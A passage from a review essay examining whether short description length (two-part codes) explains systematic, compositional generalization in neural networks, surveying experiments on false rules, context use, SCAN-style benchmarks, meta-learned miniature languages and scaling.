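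Across all settings, the predicted and observed switch points had a correlation of 0.976. Making colour less reliable caused networks to stop relying on it sooner. Adding watermark patterns, which lengthens the description of that feature, delayed the switch to watermarks. Real networks switched gradually, though, while the best two-part code switches all at once.

This strongly supports the two-part code as a theory of which features a network uses, at least when the features are few and separate. But the experiment counts a feature as simple if a similar network learns it from few examples. It therefore predicts how networks behave on mixed data from how quickly they learn each feature alone. It doesn't show that the features they use have short descriptions in any other language.

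### A false rule with more constants

If training pushes models towards short descriptions, a model trained on equal numbers of correct and incorrect answers might favour the correct ones, since one rule generates them all. Krestnikov (2026) tested this in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* with 5,000 mathematics problems, each appearing once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. The wrong solutions contained either random errors or errors from a single false rule for each type of problem.

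Researchers usually compare the probability of the correct answer with that of one wrong answer, which can make a model appear to prefer the correct answer when it doesn't. Suppose a model copies the frequencies in its training data, where half the answers are correct and the other half are split evenly among ten wrong answers. The model gives the correct answer a probability of 50% and each wrong answer 5%. The correct answer therefore gets 91% of the combined probability when compared with any one wrong answer, even though the ten wrong answers together are as probable as the correct one.

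Krestnikov therefore added up the probabilities of all the errors that could have occurred:

share = P(correct) / [P(correct) + Σᵢ P(falseᵢ)].

A model that copies frequencies now scores exactly 50%, however many forms the error takes. In a transformer with 86 million weights, the correct answer's share was 59.0% when the errors were random. Comparing the correct answer only with the wrong answer in the training data would have given 77.6%. When the errors followed a single false rule, the share was 48.8%, slightly below 50% mostly because the false answers were slightly shorter.

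To vary description length directly, Krestnikov made a false rule for multiplication that adds an offset to the correct product. The rule divides the first number by L and uses the remainder to choose from a list of L offsets. If L is 4 and the offsets are 3, 7, 2 and 5, then for 6 × 7 the rule divides 6 by 4, and the remainder of 2 selects the third offset, which is 2. The false answer is therefore 44. A longer list makes the rule longer without changing the rest of the calculation. The accompanying table shows the correct answer's share at 86 million weights.

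| Compared with | 1 constant | 4 constants | 16 constants | 64 constants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The one false answer in the training data | 55.6% | 60.7% | 67.2% | 71.8% |
| Every false answer the rule could give | 55.6% | 51.9% | 52.6% | 51.3% |

The values in the first row rise as the false rule gets longer because a network that hasn't fully learned the table spreads its probability over several false answers, so each one gets less. This can look like networks increasingly rejecting longer false rules, but the rise disappears in the second row, which adds these probabilities together. An earlier experiment with several competing false rules had the same flaw. Going from one rule to two raised the older measure from 47% to 79%, while the corrected share stayed at about 48%. Krestnikov has withdrawn the claim that the preference depends on the false rule's description length.

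The flat result isn't evidence against two-part codes in general. Since each problem appears once with each answer, the shortest code for the training data gives the correct answer half the probability, however long the false rule is. Storing even the longest table would shorten the total code. If there are 18 possible offsets, a table of 64 takes about 270 bits, while knowing the right offset saves about 4 bits on every false answer, or more than 5,000 bits over the roughly 1,300 problems in the test. A learner that minimized the total length would therefore store the false rule along with the true one.

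Making the errors predictable had a clearer effect. In models with 418 million to 3.08 billion weights, the correct answer's share was about 55 to 57% when the errors were random, and between 43 and 45% when a digit in the problem determined which error appeared. Even then, the correct answer was more probable than the particular false answer used in training. Predictable errors are also shorter to store, so the experiment can't separate the two explanations. The result still matters for systematicity, because a network can apply a false rule as systematically as a true one.

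### Information in the weights or in the context

A network's description can also get shorter because the information it needs is in its input. Uzunoglu, Van Durme and Khashabi (2026), in *Information Abundance Paradox*, studied how the text available during training affects what a model stores. They define

I_k(ρ) = min I(W; τ), over all ways of training and predicting with a loss of at most ρ,

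where k is the length of the context and I(W; τ) is the number of bits that the weights W hold about the task τ. They prove that a longer context can never raise this minimum, because a model can always ignore the added text. The theorem says what is possible, though, and a trained network may store more than it needs.

In one experiment, models with 20 to 750 million weights were trained on 10 billion tokens of long books, with only the context length changed. Accuracy on questions without supporting text was highest with contexts of about 2,048 tokens, then fell. Loss on ordinary text was lowest at about 8,192 tokens. The best context length depended partly on the length of the test items, so a mismatch between training and test lengths may explain some of the decline.

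In a more controlled experiment, they fine-tuned Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion weights on questions from fields such as law and health. Each question came with eight documents, and they varied how many were from the right field. Models trained with more documents from the right field did better when the test documents supported the right answer, but worse when there were no documents or misleading ones. Updating only the attention layers made models depend more on the documents, while updating only the MLP layers made them more accurate without documents.

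Uzunoglu and colleagues trained small transformers (0.3 to 7.5 million weights) on artificial tasks, with worked examples in the context. As the number of examples grew, the models relied on them more for operations on bits and strings. Reliance did not increase for addition modulo 10, and it increased for a letter-substitution cipher only with the longest context. In the tasks where reliance grew, the average gradient size during training fell. Uzunoglu and colleagues take this as a sign that using the examples was the simpler solution, but gradient size is only an indirect measure of complexity.

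A shorter model code can therefore have two very different causes. One is that the network always receives the full table of sums in its context, so it needs only a rule for looking up entries. Its weights would take far fewer bits than a stored table, but it couldn't add 37 and 45 without that table. The other is that the network has learned to apply whatever rule the context demonstrates, which would be a general and reusable skill.

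### What small networks show about large ones

Small networks are good evidence about what is possible, even if large networks behave differently. The counting and addition networks show that a score based on description length can select an exact rule from a few hundred examples. The parity experiment shows that a good score isn't enough if the optimizer can't find its minimum.

These experiments are weaker evidence about how often large networks find such rules. The genetic algorithm tried about 3 billion altered networks in each full run to find solutions with around ten units. Nobody could search the weights of a large language model this way, and Abudy and colleagues haven't tested their penalty on transformers.

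Trends can also change with model size. In Krestnikov's main experiment, models with 26 million weights or fewer showed no preference for correct answers over random errors on the corrected measure, though it is less reliable for models that small. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) found that transformers with wider MLP layers memorized more. In its fitted model of their behaviour, the penalty for complexity fell exponentially with width. If that continued in larger models, they would be more likely to store separate cases. Qiu and colleagues found that larger networks have shorter codes at equal loss, which suggests the opposite, but their code measures how efficiently a network learns and may not detect this kind of memorization.

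Large language models also have much shorter descriptions relative to their training data. The golden network for aⁿbⁿ takes 139 bits and its training data about 1,530, a ratio of about 9%. For toy English, the ratio is 39%. A language model trained on 20 tokens per weight and described at 1 bit per weight adds only 0.05 bits per token to a loss of about 3 bits, or less than 2%. With so much data, even special cases are worth storing. A fact that takes 20 bits to store and saves 5 bits each time it appears shortens the total description if it appears more than four times, so rewarding brevity in a large model would still leave it with a very long list of facts beside its rules.

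## Tests of whether models recombine what they know

If description length captures systematicity, it should agree with other tests of systematicity. Many researchers have tested whether networks can handle new combinations of familiar parts. Most of these tests don't measure description length, so their results provide an independent check on the definition.

### Hadley's three levels

In 1994 Robert Hadley distinguished three levels of systematicity by how new the combinations are. Vegner and colleagues use his levels to sort modern benchmarks.

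A learner with weak systematicity can process familiar words in new combinations, as long as it has seen each word in the same grammatical position. After training on "John loves Mary", "Jim loves John" and "Mary loves Jim", it can process "Mary loves John", because it has seen Mary as a subject and John as an object. A learner with quasi-systematicity can also do this for sentences inside other sentences, if its training included simple sentences with each word in the matching position. A learner with strong systematicity can also process a word in a position where it has never seen that word. For example, someone who has heard the name Mathilde only in "Sigurd knows Mathilde" can still understand "Mathilde knows Sigurd".

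Some well-known benchmarks test only the lowest level. SCAN has 20,910 commands, such as "jump opposite left and walk thrice", which a network must translate into a sequence of actions. When researchers withhold 98% of the commands at random, each test command without a conjunction still appears in the training set about eight times on average. In a harder version, the training set contains "run" only by itself, and the network is then tested on "run twice and jump".

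A benchmark can also make a network look less systematic than it is. In COGS, networks translate sentences into logical formulas. When other researchers removed irrelevant symbols from the formulas and changed the variable numbering, without changing what the formulas meant, the same kinds of network did much better on new sentence structures. Conversely, a network may succeed on a benchmark by using tricks that need no structured representations.

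Vegner and colleagues point out that strong systematicity is hard to test in large language models because nobody knows every position in which a word appeared in the training data. The clearest evidence comes from small networks whose training data researchers control completely.

### How varied the training data are

In *Systematic Generalization in Language Models Scales with Information Entropy*, Wold, Charpentier and Simon (2025) tested a form of strong systematicity with a modified version of SCAN. Each command joined two clauses, each with one of eight verbs, as in "squat twice and crawl opposite left". In commands with "and", the verb "jump" never appeared in the first clause during training but always appeared there in the test. In commands with "after", the same was true of the second clause.

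Wold and colleagues varied how unpredictable the verb in the second clause was, which they measured by its entropy,

H = −Σ p(v) log₂ p(v),

where p(v) is the share of training commands with verb v in that clause. If the verb is always "jump", H is 0 bits. If all eight verbs are equally common, H is 3 bits. There are several ways to get 2 bits. The clause can contain four verbs equally often, or it can contain "jump" 63% of the time and each of the other seven about 5% of the time.

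Accuracy rose with entropy in all three standard types of network they trained. At 2 bits, the transformer got nearly every test command right when all eight verbs appeared in the second clause, but only about 80% when four did. All three types did poorly at 1 bit. Training the transformer on 6,000 different commands instead of 3,000 made little difference. A fourth network, built to treat all verbs as interchangeable, solved the task at every level of entropy.

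A description-length calculation predicts some of these results. Suppose a network stores the action for each verb in a table, at 3 bits per entry. During training, seven verbs appear in the first clause and k in the second. Separate tables for the two clauses take 21 + 3k bits, while one shared table takes 24, so sharing saves 3(k − 1) bits. Only the shared table gives the network an action for "jump" in the first clause.

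| Verbs in the second clause | Entropy if equally common | Bits saved by sharing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 3 |
| 4 | 2 | 9 |
| 8 | 3 | 21 |

With one verb, sharing does not shorten the description, so a preference for short descriptions does not favor sharing. Sharing shortens the description more as the number of verbs grows, and accuracy also rose with the number of verbs. At the same entropy, sharing shortens the description more for eight verbs than for four, which matches the transformer's results.

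However, the calculation gives the same 21-bit saving whenever all eight verbs appear, even if some are rare. At 1 bit of entropy, each of the seven rarer verbs can still appear in the second clause of about 120 of the 6,000 training commands, more than enough to fill in a table. The shortest description would use a shared table and pass the test, but the networks did poorly and improved only as the verbs became more evenly distributed. Description length predicts which regularity is worth learning here, but not how much exposure a network needs to learn it.

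### Rules that stop at the edge of the training range

In 2023, Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni presented a way of training networks specifically to recombine what they know as an answer to Fodor and Pylyshyn. In each training item, a transformer received a few examples from a new miniature language and then had to interpret a new phrase. For example, if "dax" means a green disc, "dax fep" means three green discs and "zup" means a red disc, then "zup fep" means three red discs. The transformer was trained on 100,000 such languages, so it had to work out each language's rules from the examples.

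Goodale and Mascarenhas tested a version of this network that its developers had called perfectly systematic. In its training, every word like "fep" produced between two and eight discs. The network could learn a new word that meant repeating a disc any number of times in that range, though less reliably for longer outputs. It couldn't learn to repeat a disc nine times or to produce it just once, even when the examples contained the exact answer to copy. They also trained a new network without any rules of length four. It couldn't reliably learn to repeat a disc four times, although its training included rules of lengths three and five.

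The original network also made errors within its range. Goodale and Mascarenhas generated 100 random phrases and tested the network on each with every assignment of words to colours. It got 51 phrases right under every assignment, 24 under some and 25 under none. On one phrase, its accuracy was 62% when it had to use green in a new way and 16% when it had to use yellow in a new way.

A short program would not have these limits. In Python, `x*n` repeats a string x any number of times. Restricting it to between two and eight repetitions takes something like `x*n*(1<n<9)`, which is eight characters, or 64 bits, longer. Excluding four takes another seven characters. A learner that chose the shortest Python rule consistent with its training would therefore have continued to nine and filled in the gap at four. But how far the shortest rule extends depends on the description language. A standard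 transformer has no loop that can run an arbitrary number of times, so it may need a separate mechanism for each number of repetitions.

*From Frege to chatGPT* (2024) defends such networks, arguing that training on many miniature languages can give a network a learning procedure that recombines parts well within that family of languages, and that human compositional ability may have similar limits. Goodale and Mascarenhas strongly suspect that people would have no trouble with a missing four, but they didn't test this. *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy* (2025) also found examples on which Lake and Baroni's network failed to recombine parts correctly.

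The same training method has worked for visual puzzles. In *Compositional-ARC*, Mondorf, Zhou and colleagues (2025) made puzzles in which an object's shape, its colour and the presence of a particular neighbour each determined a change, such as a rotation or a move. The examples showed these changes singly and in pairs, and the network had to apply all three at once. A network with 5.7 million weights solved 87% of the test puzzles, averaged over four ways of dividing the data. When the examples left out the pairs, its accuracy fell to 21%. A network that had learned to apply any list of changes in turn should have needed to see only the single changes, so this one seems able to combine only about one more change than its examples show.

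In the main comparison, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and o3-mini each solved fewer than 3% of the puzzles, while the small network solved 78%. A specialized model with 8 billion weights also solved 78% after further training on the examples in the test puzzles, but only 0.7% without it. The general-purpose models date from early 2025 or before, so their scores are weak evidence about current models, but they do show that a much more capable model can be worse at a particular kind of recombination than a small network trained on it.

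### Whether a model uses its parts as parts

A model may give correct answers in one form without having a part it can reuse in another. Yanaka and Yamamoto (2026) tested this in *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning*, using sentences from real reviews. In "I do not call customer service often", "not" is the negation cue and "call customer service often" is its scope, the part of the sentence it affects.

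Yanaka and Yamamoto gave two language models ten worked examples and then a new sentence. In one task, the models had to find the cue. In the others, they had to give the scope, in four formats. Yanaka and Yamamoto compared the results with those of simple heuristics.

| Task | GPT-J, 6 billion weights | Qwen3, 4 billion weights | Heuristic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the cue | 62.0% | 64.3% | 64.7% |
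| Copy out the scope | 56.9% | 76.0% | 55.7% |
| Put brackets around the scope | 22.6% | 69.8% | 55.7% |
| Give the last word of the scope | 24.5% | 32.6% | 56.9% |
| Mark each token 0 or 1 | 0% | 0% | 55.7% |

The shortest description of these abilities would contain one procedure for finding the scope and a brief instruction for each format. Anyone who can copy out a phrase can also say its last word, but Qwen3 copied out the scope correctly more than twice as often as it gave the last word. In this respect, Qwen3 resembles the "punctate" minds that Fodor and Pylyshyn described, though the format may explain some of the failures. Marking tokens with 0 and 1, for instance, requires counting them exactly, which has nothing to do with negation.

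Yanaka and Yamamoto then looked for reusable representations of the tasks inside the models. They extracted a vector from a model's activity while it processed worked examples, and inserted it while the model processed a new sentence without examples. If the model then performs the task, the vector can replace the examples. They tested only sentences that the model had got right with examples. The best vectors for finding the cue worked about 90% of the time in GPT-J and 80% in Qwen3, while those for finding the scope worked between 0 and 50% of the time. The models therefore seem to have a reusable representation of the easier task, finding the cue, but a much less reliable one for finding the scope.

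Cao and Wang found stronger evidence of reusable parts in the small T5 models they trained to turn sentences into logical formulas. Their protocol classifies a proposed mechanism as unsupported, present but not shown to be in use, causally used, or undetermined. They applied it to two explanations of the models' success: that the network attaches a role to each name, and that it represents the relation in a pattern spread across its activity.

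Cao and Wang judged the role explanation "causally used". Moving the role signal from one sentence to a matched one affected the output by 0.337 more than the best control did, against a threshold of 0.245. They reached the same verdict in all five training runs and in a larger T5 model. On part of SLOG, an established benchmark, two of three runs gave this verdict and the third was undetermined. When they weakened the connection between the network's reading and writing halves to a quarter of its strength, a probe could still read the roles, but the verdict dropped to "present". None of the 36 candidates they tested for the other explanation passed, though other kinds of spread-out pattern remain untested.

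Description length predicts that a network that handles many names will have something like roles. Fifty names form 2,450 ordered pairs of a doer and a recipient, but a network with roles needs only the 50 names and two role labels. A spread-out pattern could have an equally short description, though, so the definition doesn't predict which mechanism Cao and Wang would find. A short description may also include parts that don't affect the output.

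### Does scale improve recombination?

The most favourable evidence comes from *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization* (Redhardt, Akram and Schug, 2025). They built families of tasks by combining up to K modules from a set of M, and trained simple networks on some of the combinations. Their definition of such a family requires the length of the shortest program for combining the modules (the Kolmogorov complexity) to grow more slowly than exponentially as K increases.

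With enough training tasks, larger networks consistently did better on combinations they had never seen. With 16 modules, combined up to three at a time, large enough networks were almost perfect whether the task was given as a list of modules, a sentence or a few examples. Redhardt and colleagues also proved that the number of neurons a general solution needs grows only in proportion to the number of modules. Thirty-two modules can form 906,192 sets of six, and a network that memorized every set would need far more neurons than one that had learned the modules. Larger networks have more room to memorize, so Redhardt and colleagues take their success as evidence that networks tend to learn solutions with short descriptions, but they didn't measure the description length of the trained networks.

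Size helped only when every module appeared in the training tasks and the modules didn't fall into groups that never mixed. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025), in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, similarly found that vision models recombine better when their data contain more varied concepts and combinations, and that more data alone isn't enough.

Other studies found no consistent benefit from size. *COGITAO* (2025) reports no significant improvement on new combinations of visual changes as networks grew from 1 to 25 million weights. Wold and colleagues also saw no improvement with size while choosing settings for their networks. *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) found that larger networks were steadily better at combining known relations but not at drawing analogies. Networks with layers 64 units wide almost never learned to draw analogies.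 Those with 128 or 256 units learned more often, but widening the layers to 512 units made it harder again.

How a model learns the task also matters. *A Survey on Compositional Generalization in Applications* (2023) describes an earlier study of translating sentences into formal queries. Larger models did no better, or did worse, when fine-tuned on the task, but did better when the prompt included examples. *Compositional Steering of Large Language Models with Steering Tokens* (2026) reports that success at following three instructions about behaviour at once rose from 52.1% for a model with 8 billion weights to 61.4% for one with 14 billion.

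In *What Do Current Systematic Generalization Tasks Miss?*, Qi, Ye and Bian (2026) designed a harder test called TranSGrid. A network receives two six-by-six boards of digits and must find moves that turn the first into the second. The moves shift or swap rows and columns, or rotate small blocks. Qi and colleagues trained seven transformers on 30 million examples with one to nine moves. The ordinary test used random moves, while TranSGrid included many sequences whose moves partly cancel each other.

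| Weights | Ordinary test | TranSGrid | Hardest third of TranSGrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 25.8% | 16.1% | 0.3% |
| 11 million | 71.3% | 32.1% | 5.4% |
| 88 million | 79.6% | 55.3% | 15.8% |

Larger networks did better, but the gap between the tests remained even for sequences no longer than those in training. When Qi and colleagues changed these puzzles so that the moves affected separate parts of the board, the largest network's success rate rose to 78.4%.

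The rules for the moves are equally short in both tests, so their length can't explain the gap. Search may be part of the difficulty. With 86 possible moves at each step, there are about 2.6 × 10¹⁷ sequences of nine. A short program could try them all, but it would take far more computation than one of these networks performs. But search isn't the whole explanation, because when Qi and colleagues supplied every move except the last, leaving only 86 options, the largest network still solved only 65.3% of the puzzles. It probably failed to track the state of the board through the earlier moves.

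*Distilling Answer Set Programming Theories from Large Language Models* (2026) shows that current frontier models can write short, reusable rules when asked. Language models wrote rules in a logic programming language, and a program used them to answer questions about images or videos. Three of four frontier models reached 100% on CLEVR, a set of questions about simple shapes. The fourth, GPT-5, scored 41.8% on another set, GQA, mostly because its rules gave no answer rather than a wrong one. But the tests didn't withhold any combinations, and a model that can write a rule doesn't necessarily use it in its own processing.

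### Could any result count against the definition?

Someone who defines systematicity as short description length can answer each of these failures by saying that the network's description wasn't short enough. On this view, a network that can repeat a disc eight times but not nine must contain a list of cases, and a general rule would have been shorter.

This reply is circular if the failure is the only evidence that the description is long. A defender could then infer a short description from every success and a long one from every failure, so no result could count against the definition. Kolmogorov complexity makes the problem worse because nobody can prove that a network's shortest description is long. If a network behaved systematically but had a long measured code, a defender could still say that a shorter one exists.

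The reply can be tested once someone fixes a code in advance, and in simple codes it is sometimes false. When "jump" was always the verb in the second clause, separate tables and a shared table both took 24 bits, but only the shared table passes the test. Even when the system that fails does take more bits, the difference can be tiny. The program that stops at eight repetitions is only 64 bits longer than the one that never stops, yet it fails for every number above eight. No current method could detect a 64-bit difference in a network whose code takes 100 million bits.

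A defender could instead require a short description of the correct answers to every possible combination, not just those in the training data. This excludes the separate tables, because they give no answer for "jump" in the first clause. But it also makes success on new combinations part of the definition, so description length would no longer explain why systematic networks recombine well.

The claim is better stated as a prediction that, among networks with the same training loss, those with shorter codes should do better on new combinations. The evidence so far is mixed. In Shaw and colleagues' parity experiment, only the transformer with the much shorter code handled longer sequences. But Do and colleagues' pruned picture-drawing networks differed in how orderly they were, even though they all had the same length under a simple code.

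Wold and colleagues' task would allow a more direct test. Researchers could train many transformers at 1 bit of entropy, stop each at the same training loss and measure its code length before testing it with "jump" in the first clause. If the networks with shorter codes did no better, that would be evidence against defining systematicity by length under that code, and a defender of the definition couldn't reply that the networks' descriptions weren't short enough.
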